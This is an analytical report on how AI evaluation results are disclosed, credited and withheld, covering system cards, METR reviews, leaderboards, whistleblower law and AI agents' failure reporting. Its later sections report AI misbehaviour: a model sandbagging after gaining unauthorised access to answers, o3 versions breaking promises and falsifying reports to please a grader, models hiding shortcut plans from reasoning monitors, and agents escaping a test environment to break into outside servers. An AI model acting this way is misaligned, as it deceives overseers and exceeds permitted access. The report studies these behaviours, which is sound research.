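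Telling observers men's and women's actual scores corrected their predictions on the female subjects but did not remove the gap on the male ones. The second experiment found that human resources staff treated men and women differently largely because of their beliefs about performance. The experiments show that this kind of bias exists, but not how much of the tenure gap it explains.

Naming each person's contribution might help women get credit for joint work. In sociology, where the order of authors reflects their contributions, Sarsons and colleagues found no sign that joint work hurt women's chances of tenure. Being first author was associated with a 5% increase in the chance of tenure for both sexes. But sociology also has more women than economics, so the order of names may not be the reason.

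For an AI developer, uneven credit weakens the case for reports without names. In the earlier example, such reports gave each team an incentive of 0.125, because outsiders equally split the credit for an improvement worth 0.25. Suppose they instead split it in the ratio 8.4 to 1.8, which is how departments treated a man and a woman who wrote a paper together. The favoured team's incentive would rise to 0.21, and the other's would fall to 0.04, which is less than the 0.083 that each team gets under the consensus rule. Outsiders who regard building a model as the real achievement might favour trainers over evaluators this much.

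This calculation assumes that people know how outsiders will divide the credit, and the economists apparently did not. Sarsons and colleagues asked 389 of them how much a joint paper in a leading journal would raise their chance of tenure, if a paper written alone would raise it by 15%. Men's answers averaged 12.1% and women's 12.2%. The question did not mention the co-author's sex, but nothing in the answers suggests that women expected a penalty. Unequal credit need not lead the people who lose by it to work less if they do not expect it.

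### Protection for people who report incidents

Aviation regulators have long tried to make it less risky to admit a mistake. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is a form of partial disclosure in which each observer sees only part of the record. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator can punish them, but it generally waives fines and licence suspensions for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

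The American system has offered protection from the beginning, so its report count cannot show how many people would have come forward without that protection. Denmark allows a rough comparison. A 2001 law there promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, except in cases such as sabotage or drug use. According to an aviation industry working group, controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year and filed more than 900 in the first year under the law.

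An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about the effect of protection. The same law made it an offence not to report an incident, and the launch of the system drew attention to reporting. Controllers may also have started reporting minor events they would once have ignored. No comparison group of controllers had the new duty without the protection.

The Danish case is the most directly relevant to the honesty penalty. Danish controllers risked prosecution, so removing the threat could have made more difference to them than to the workers in the experiments by Sloof and colleagues, who stood to lose only a few euros. Confidentiality would also have spared the controllers some embarrassment. The number of reports is not enough to tell which of the two mattered more, or whether controllers became more or less careful once an honest report could no longer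 harm them.

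## How AI developers report evaluation results in practice

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish long reports on how they tested them, but they rarely explain who decided what to include. In the theory, outsiders need to know this disclosure rule to tell what a missing result means or whom to blame for it.

### System cards and sign-off

A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and the safeguards the developer has added. The developer's staff run most of the tests, and outside specialists run the others. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes a section on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

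AI developers credit contributors in very different ways. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 listed people by role, including those who worked on evaluation and on the system card. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors, too many for an outsider to connect any one of them with a particular finding. Employers can use OpenAI's list to judge individual evaluators, while Google's list mostly affects opinions of the company.

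*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more revealing format. It assesses the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, might contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk was very low but not negligible. The report names its four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic released it with both the internal review and a separate review by METR. Reviewers who sign their own document can record a disagreement without persuading the authors, provided the company cannot withhold the review.

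Companies' published policies state who approves a model's release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide. Neither policy specifies who must consent before a result goes into the system card, or whether the evaluation team can insist on including it.

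The disclosure rule for system cards is therefore not public. It probably resembles the leader rule, with senior managers as the leader. They care about the product's reputation, so outsiders might read a missing result as bad news for the company without learning whether the trainers or the evaluators wanted to withhold it. But this is a guess, and outsiders who don't know the rule have little reason to blame anyone for a missing result. In the earlier example with opposed stakes, not knowing the rule raised each team's silence belief from 0 to 0.45.

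A delay in reporting can also make missing results hard to interpret. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card, a shorter kind of system card, until April 16. Google described the March release as experimental and said it had already tested the model. For three weeks, users could not tell whether Google had bad results or had not finished writing the card.

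### The cross-evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own models. Its results were mixed:

- The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them.
- They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
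- In tests of whether models make up facts, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more.
- In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall.

Anthropic published its results separately, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarises them. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. It was more concerned about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini than about comparable Claude models, especially because those three were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests.

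Each company therefore published some results that favoured its competitor. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either company published everything. Readers would need a list of tests, fixed in advance, to see whether any results were missing.

OpenAI's description of the exercise covers the models, settings and safeguards, but doesn't mention either company having a veto over the other's report. A veto would have been weaker than usual because OpenAI tested Claude through a publicly available service, so Anthropic could not have stopped it from collecting much of the evidence. But both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests, and either could refuse to help next time if it disliked what the other published.

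The stakes were also fairly low. By the time the reports came out, GPT-5 had replaced the OpenAI models that Anthropic tested, and OpenAI responded to several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5. A bad result about an old model harms its developer less than the same result would on the day of release. Each company also had findings about the other, which may have discouraged both from withholding results or exaggerating faults.

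OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had more practice running them. The warning matters for reputations because an employer or customer might otherwise mistake differences in access for differences in skill.

Another report on several developers' models disclosed less about whose models did what. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models had exceeded the permitted scope of a hacking test. In its account of outside cyber tests, OpenAI disclosed that two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 involved models from another lab, which OpenAI did not name. To compare the developers, readers also need to know how many attempts each one's models made. For example, if OpenAI's model made 20 attempts and the other lab's models made 170, both would have exceeded the scope in 10% of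 attempts.

### What METR may publish

An outside evaluator can weaken a developer's control over disclosure only if it has the right to publish. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR asked people not to call these tests audits.

METR published its later report on GPT-5 with redactions. Sato, who works at METR, explained that these covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report sent to OpenAI. None affected METR's conclusions.

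For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make those deployments very hard to stop. The companies approved the release of their non-public information but had no right to approve the report itself.

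The companies could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving that information. As in Dye's model, this creates uncertainty, because a company missing from the report may have left or may never have taken part. Suppose that a tenth of the missing companies left because of bad findings, and that half of the rest would also have had bad findings. The chance that a missing company had bad findings, or would have had them, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, barely more than the 50% that readers would have assumed anyway.

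METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with the companies it assesses affected the design of the pilot and its willingness to challenge redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An evaluator in this position has its own career concerns, because the companies decide whether it will get access again.

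The terms of review have not improved steadily, as the table shows. In October 2026, METR conducted its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell the public |
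|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep the findings confidential | Nothing about its findings |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Leave silently, or redact its own information | Its conclusions, and any redactions it judged highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Whatever Anthropic did not block |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |

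An unused veto is only weak reassurance. If Anthropic had blocked the misalignment review, most readers would probably never have heard of it. An evaluator who knows the company can veto a review may also soften the draft before the company sees it.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that the company could still demand redactions.

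In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

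METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could publish that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could report that the redactions existed and mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

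The published evidence leaves plenty of room for disagreement. It centres on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Evidence that might settle the matter was redacted, so readers have to rely partly on METR's judgement. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

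This is partial disclosure in which each observer sees only part of the record. It avoids one problem in Dye's model, because readers know that the missing evidence exists. But they can't infer that the evidence is bad for Anthropic, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to withhold it whatever it showed about risk. The same finding may also affect Anthropic's reputation differently with different observers. Rapid progress, for example, might impress a customer and alarm a regulator.

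METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

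A reader as sceptical as the buyer in Grossman's apple market would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean almost 2. The experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that most readers are less sceptical, so a vague statement can mislead them even when it is true.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier report more sharply, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. These reviews show that METR will criticise a company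 publicly, but they cannot show what it chose to leave out.

Outsiders disagreed about how much secrecy was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, but also backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company's evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued before the assessment appeared that the public needs to see such evidence because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator cannot simply certify that a company has met a standard. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

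Anthropic, however, said in its October announcement that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, and that an evaluator with deep access could share reasoned conclusions instead of the information itself. That works best when experts agree on how to interpret the evidence, as accountants largely do when auditing a company. In this case, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

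Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would pay for this work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

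### Audits and selective reporting

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Alexander Wan and colleagues published that December, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure, covering their models' data, computing power, risks, use and evaluation.

| Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
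| Average of all 13 | 41 |

The average was 58 in 2024, but the index's indicators have since changed, so stricter criteria may explain part of the fall. The scores also measure whether companies disclose the information on the list, so readers cannot tell from them whether a company ran other tests and withheld the results.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined how well 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 later evaluations covered social effects such as bias and environmental impact. Developers' coverage was thin, and in some areas it had declined over time. Outside evaluators were more thorough, but they could not report on matters that only the developers knew about, such as training data and the cost of building a model.

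The best-known measurement of selective reporting is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025). It analyses about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Users of this website compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns their votes into public scores.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. This practice can greatly inflate the published score even if every vote is genuine. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, because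 the version with the highest score is the one that chance helped most.

Access to the site's data was unequal as well. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 29.7%. Companies can use this data to tailor their models to the site's users.

LMArena, which runs the site, said that the paper contained factual errors, that LMArena had announced its policy on private tests in 2024, and that any developer could submit models for testing. It also argued that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, so they had an interest in the result too.

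LMArena's reply addresses fairness between developers more than selection. If every company could test 27 versions, the competition would be more even, but readers would still not know how many versions a developer had tested to get a given score. Publishing the number of private tests would let readers allow for this without revealing any unreleased model's score.

Meta's case also shows why people need to know which version a company tested. An experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site in April 2025. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it.

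### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to staff who deal with outside evaluators. It followed an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

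OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published their letter to the company on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said it had parted ways with them the previous week after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details of what the researchers had done.

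The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

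The public record does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the messages or explained which policy they broke, and both sides have reputations to protect. Outsiders also do not know whether other employees shared similar information and kept their jobs. The case therefore does not establish that OpenAI punishes people for reporting safety problems, or how often speaking to an evaluator leads to dismissal.

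The news can still affect what other employees expect, and in the theory, who speaks depends on those expectations. Suppose an evaluator values a job at five times the difference between the best and worst reputations that can follow from a single result. If the news makes the evaluator think that speaking carries an extra 3% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is 0.15 times that difference. In the earlier example where trainers could speak freely, a penalty just above 0.1 was enough to keep a fault hidden.

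Employees might draw this conclusion even if they accept OpenAI's account, because they still do not know what OpenAI considered unacceptable. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator and who decides when something is too sensitive to share. This would also protect confidential information better than leaving each employee to guess.

### What the law lets one employee disclose

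California and the European Union now require some disclosure from AI developers, and both protect certain people who report problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report when they release one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

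Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar right to tell readers about redactions.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, document the results and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out the detailed reporting rules. Its signatories send a full report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public.

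Neither law specifies which employees must agree before a company publishes a result. Their protections for individual staff are closer to a unilateral rule, but both laws limit what staff can report and to whom.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors and former staff |
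| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Where they can go directly | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The company's own reporting channel or the authorities |
| Whether they can go public | The act gives no protection for this | Only under certain conditions |

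Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employees may go public if the authorities fail to act within the time allowed, usually three months. Employees may go public immediately if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

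So one employee can go to a regulator in either place without colleagues' consent, but cannot publish whatever result they like. A finding that a model gives working help with a cyberattack may not qualify in California, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and requires the potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator would have a stronger case if the company had also made a misleading public statement about such a risk, because the statement would itself be a violation.

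Another gap is in the protection of employees who speak to outside evaluators. METR is not a public authority, so the California act's list of recipients does not include it, although other employment laws might protect these employees. A company that invites an evaluator in can close this gap itself by promising in writing not to punish staff for answering the evaluator's questions.

The legal protections also offer the person who speaks up less than the unilateral rule does. A confidential report to a regulator may make the public safer, but future employers will not learn who found the fault. The evaluator still faces some risk of trouble at work and gets no career reward for looking carefully.

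## Tests of whether AI systems report shared failures

The laws above protect people, but AI agents may also do part of the work in a joint evaluation. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. One agent might write a test, another might run it, and a third might draft the report. They have no salary to lose, but a developer can use a model more, retrain it or replace it depending on the result. Whether this gives AI agents anything like career concerns is an empirical question.

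### What career concerns would require

In Holmström's model, workers try harder because their ability persists, employers are unsure of that ability and base later wages on their estimates of it, and workers respond to the prospect of higher pay. Any of these conditions might fail for an AI agent.

A model's ability stays the same as long as its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. But observers may not be unsure of that ability for long. With the variances used earlier, employers estimating a worker's ability would give the thousandth result a weight of only 0.001. A popular model can produce a thousand results in minutes, a number that may take a person years.

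Observers stay uncertain for longer about rare faults. If a model commits no dangerous acts in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 3,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Each new version of a model also starts with a short record.

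Observers' beliefs about a model clearly have consequences, since developers retrain models that do badly and customers switch to models that do well. Observers can form these beliefs from ordinary use as well as tests. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools. It is less clear who bears the consequences. An agent that hides a fault has usually finished its task long before anyone retrains the model, so the consequences fall on later runs.

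The remaining condition is that agents behave differently because of what observers will conclude. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was responding to what an observer would likely infer, although one case does not show how common such responses are.

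### Copies and mixed teams

If two copies of the same model share an evaluation and the developer judges only the model, every result is worth the same to both copies. The theory therefore treats them as one sender, as it does any team with perfectly correlated values. Neither copy benefits if outsiders blame the other's veto for an undisclosed result, but the copies could still hide a bad result from outsiders who do not know that a test took place, as in Dye's model.

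Copies that see the same evidence will also tend to vote alike, which makes the disclosure rule matter less. Suppose each of two agents votes to publish half the time. If their votes are independent, the team publishes 75% of results under the unilateral rule and 25% under consensus. If their votes match 90% of the time, the figures are 55% and 45%.

Copies of an AI system can have separate reputations if they have different instructions, memories or tools and the developer scores each one. But their abilities would still be similar, so differences in their scores would mostly reflect luck, as with Yildirim's identical evaluators.

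Copies of a model may explain a failure differently just because they have different roles. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a pattern in language-model agents that resembles people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. Asking agents to reflect on their own work or criticise each other's often fails to remove this bias. An author copy and a reviewer copy might therefore disagree about why something failed, even if neither has a reputation to protect.

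A team of models from different developers is closer to the cyberattack case. Suppose one company's model writes a program and a rival's model finds a security hole in it. A customer who sees the finding may give the next job to the rival's model. Mixing models makes it less likely that they all miss the same fault but also gives them opposed stakes, which affect disclosure only if the models respond to them.

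### Whether models side with their graders

The best evidence on how models respond to an observer's judgement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, which means doing what the model expects its grader to reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

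Højmark and colleagues separated the two in four steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the documents.
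4. They measured the difference in behaviour. A large difference in the direction of the grader's wishes means that the model sides with the grader.

A prompt could state the grader's wishes with less effort, but a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. The documents also have to contrast the wishes of two parties. In early trials without this contrast, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and adopted that style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

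The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. It began with harmless questions about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

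Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

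The gap between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 points. In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run the program's tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The gap widened similarly in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

The late version was also more honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. This suggests that developers could get more honest reports by rewarding honesty, at least where the grader can recognise it. But the late version broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about rewarding honesty produced most of the gap.

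To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. They also trained three models to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

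The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or kind of training, but one course project on one model is not enough evidence to tell which.

### How a training reward differs from a reputation

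A training reward resembles a career concern because behaviour that scores well becomes more common in later versions of the model, much as a worker whose work is rated highly gets better jobs.

The analogy is weaker for the observer. Holmström's employers subtract the effort they expect, and Grossman's buyers assume the worst when a seller says nothing, but an automatic grader usually applies a fixed rule. If it gives full marks to reports that omit failures, it will keep doing so however common such reports become, until someone changes the rule, so unravelling does not happen by itself. However, a developer has more control over a grader than over the public's inferences, because it can decide how many marks the grader gives for silence.

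A model's motives may also differ from career concerns in their timing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score on the current task, which is more like being paid by the piece than building a career. A model would come closer to having career concerns if it pleased graders now to avoid modification or gain influence later. The tests on o3 cannot distinguish this motive from wanting the reward for its own sake.

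Hiding failures can also spread through training without any motive at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI system's tendencies by tracing what makes a pattern of reasoning likely to survive selection and influence the system once it is in use. Suppose a model leaves out its failures in 20% of attempts. Those attempts score 0.8 on average and the others score 0.6, so the overall average is 0.64. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the new share of omissions is

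0.2 × 0.8 / 0.64 = 25%.

If the scores stay the same, more than half of all attempts contain omissions after five rounds. The calculation holds even if the omissions did not cause the higher scores and were just more common in attempts that succeeded for some other reason.

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait varies with success, and changes in the trait as it is passed on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning to solve school maths problems. It tracked three patterns of internal activity, which initially correlated with high scores, low scores or neither. This initial correlation generally predicted whether a pattern would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much. None of the patterns concerned the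 reporting of failures.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread during reinforcement learning. One possible pressure is variety in the training tasks, which could favor a strategy that works across many tasks, such as pleasing the grader, over a skill that helps with only one kind. By the same reasoning, the habit of leaving out failures would spread furthest if many different graders gave high marks to reports that only looked complete.

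### Omitted obstacles and hidden shortcuts

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists playing down problems as one of the unintended things that current AI systems routinely do to score well. But a model can also leave out a problem for other reasons.

Suppose a coding agent often fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file, but mentions them more often after its developer instructs it to report them.

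This improvement could have more than one explanation. The model may not have thought a missing file was worth mentioning until someone asked for such details. In that case, the omissions were a failure of communication, and the theory of disclosure would do little to explain them. But instructions can also indicate what a grader will look for, so a reward-seeking model might respond to them in the same way. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to keep the instructions fixed and change only what the model expects the grader to reward.

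In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) changed the training reward to penalise a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to take a shortcut, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but often took the shortcuts anyway. A developer that looked for shortcuts only in the reasoning would have missed many of them.

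The penalty worked much like the honesty penalty in people, because it punished admitting a shortcut more than taking one quietly. But the model did not need to fear punishment. Training could have made silent shortcuts more common because they avoided the penalty. Written reasoning also differs from a final report to a user or colleague.

A grader can avoid rewarding silence by detecting more omissions or by giving more credit for honest accounts. Suppose it gives 1 for a report that appears to describe a finished task, 0.4 for an honest account of what blocked the work, and 0 for an omission it detects. If it detects a share c of omissions, leaving out the obstacle scores 1 − c on average, so an honest account scores better only if c is more than 0.6. If the developer raises the mark for an honest account to 0.9, c only needs to be more than 0.1. But a model could then score 0.9 by inventing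 an obstacle and doing no work, so the grader would have to check that the obstacle existed.

### Which agent caused the failure

Before a developer can reward or penalise the members of an agent team separately, it has to work out which of them caused a failure, a problem researchers call failure attribution. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent teams, lists about ten papers from 2025 and 2026 on this and closely related problems.

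An agent whose work contains an error may have received that error from another agent. *BLADE* (2026) examines what each agent received, how it used that information, and whether its decisions met the requirements of the task. It attaches the findings to each handoff between agents as evidence, without assigning fixed blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and finds that language models identify these explanations well when researchers sample many answers.

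*POIROT* (2026) has the agents in a team assess their own part in a failure and then vote on who caused it. The experimenters plant a fault in one of two simulated teams so that they know the right answer. In a medical rehabilitation team, for example, a doctor agent misreports the severity of a patient's pain. In a team of financial traders, a news analyst agent reports an invented corporate scandal as genuine. They run each scenario ten times and compare the full procedure with a single model's verdict and with votes at earlier stages. This tests how well a group assigns blame after a failure, but not whether it would tell outsiders that one had occurred.

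An agent with a reputation to protect might avoid blaming its own side. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested for this in chains where agents, divided among several companies, pass work along. The raw results seemed to show strong self-protection. The table gives the share of faults that agents attributed correctly.

| Model and number of companies | Fault began in the agent's own company | Fault began in another company |
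|---|---|---|
| GPT, 3 companies | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT, 6 companies | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude, 3 companies | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude, 6 companies | 18.5% | 63.8% |

The pattern came from the agents' positions in the chain rather than from which company they belonged to. An agent in the company where a fault began was usually close to the point where the fault entered, so it saw the fault in the material it received and blamed someone earlier. Even when all the agents belonged to one company and had no other company to blame, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the fault entered. Dividing the chain among three companies made little difference for faults that entered at the same point. At one point, accuracy was 97.7% with one company and 97.6% with three. At another, it was 16.4% with one company and 17.3% with three.

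The result is a reason not to infer a motive from a biased answer. If a developer penalised agents according to these judgements, the agent responsible would nearly always be penalised for a fault that entered at one point and almost never for a fault that entered at another. An agent working at the second point would gain little from being careful, and its colleagues would often take the blame for its faults.

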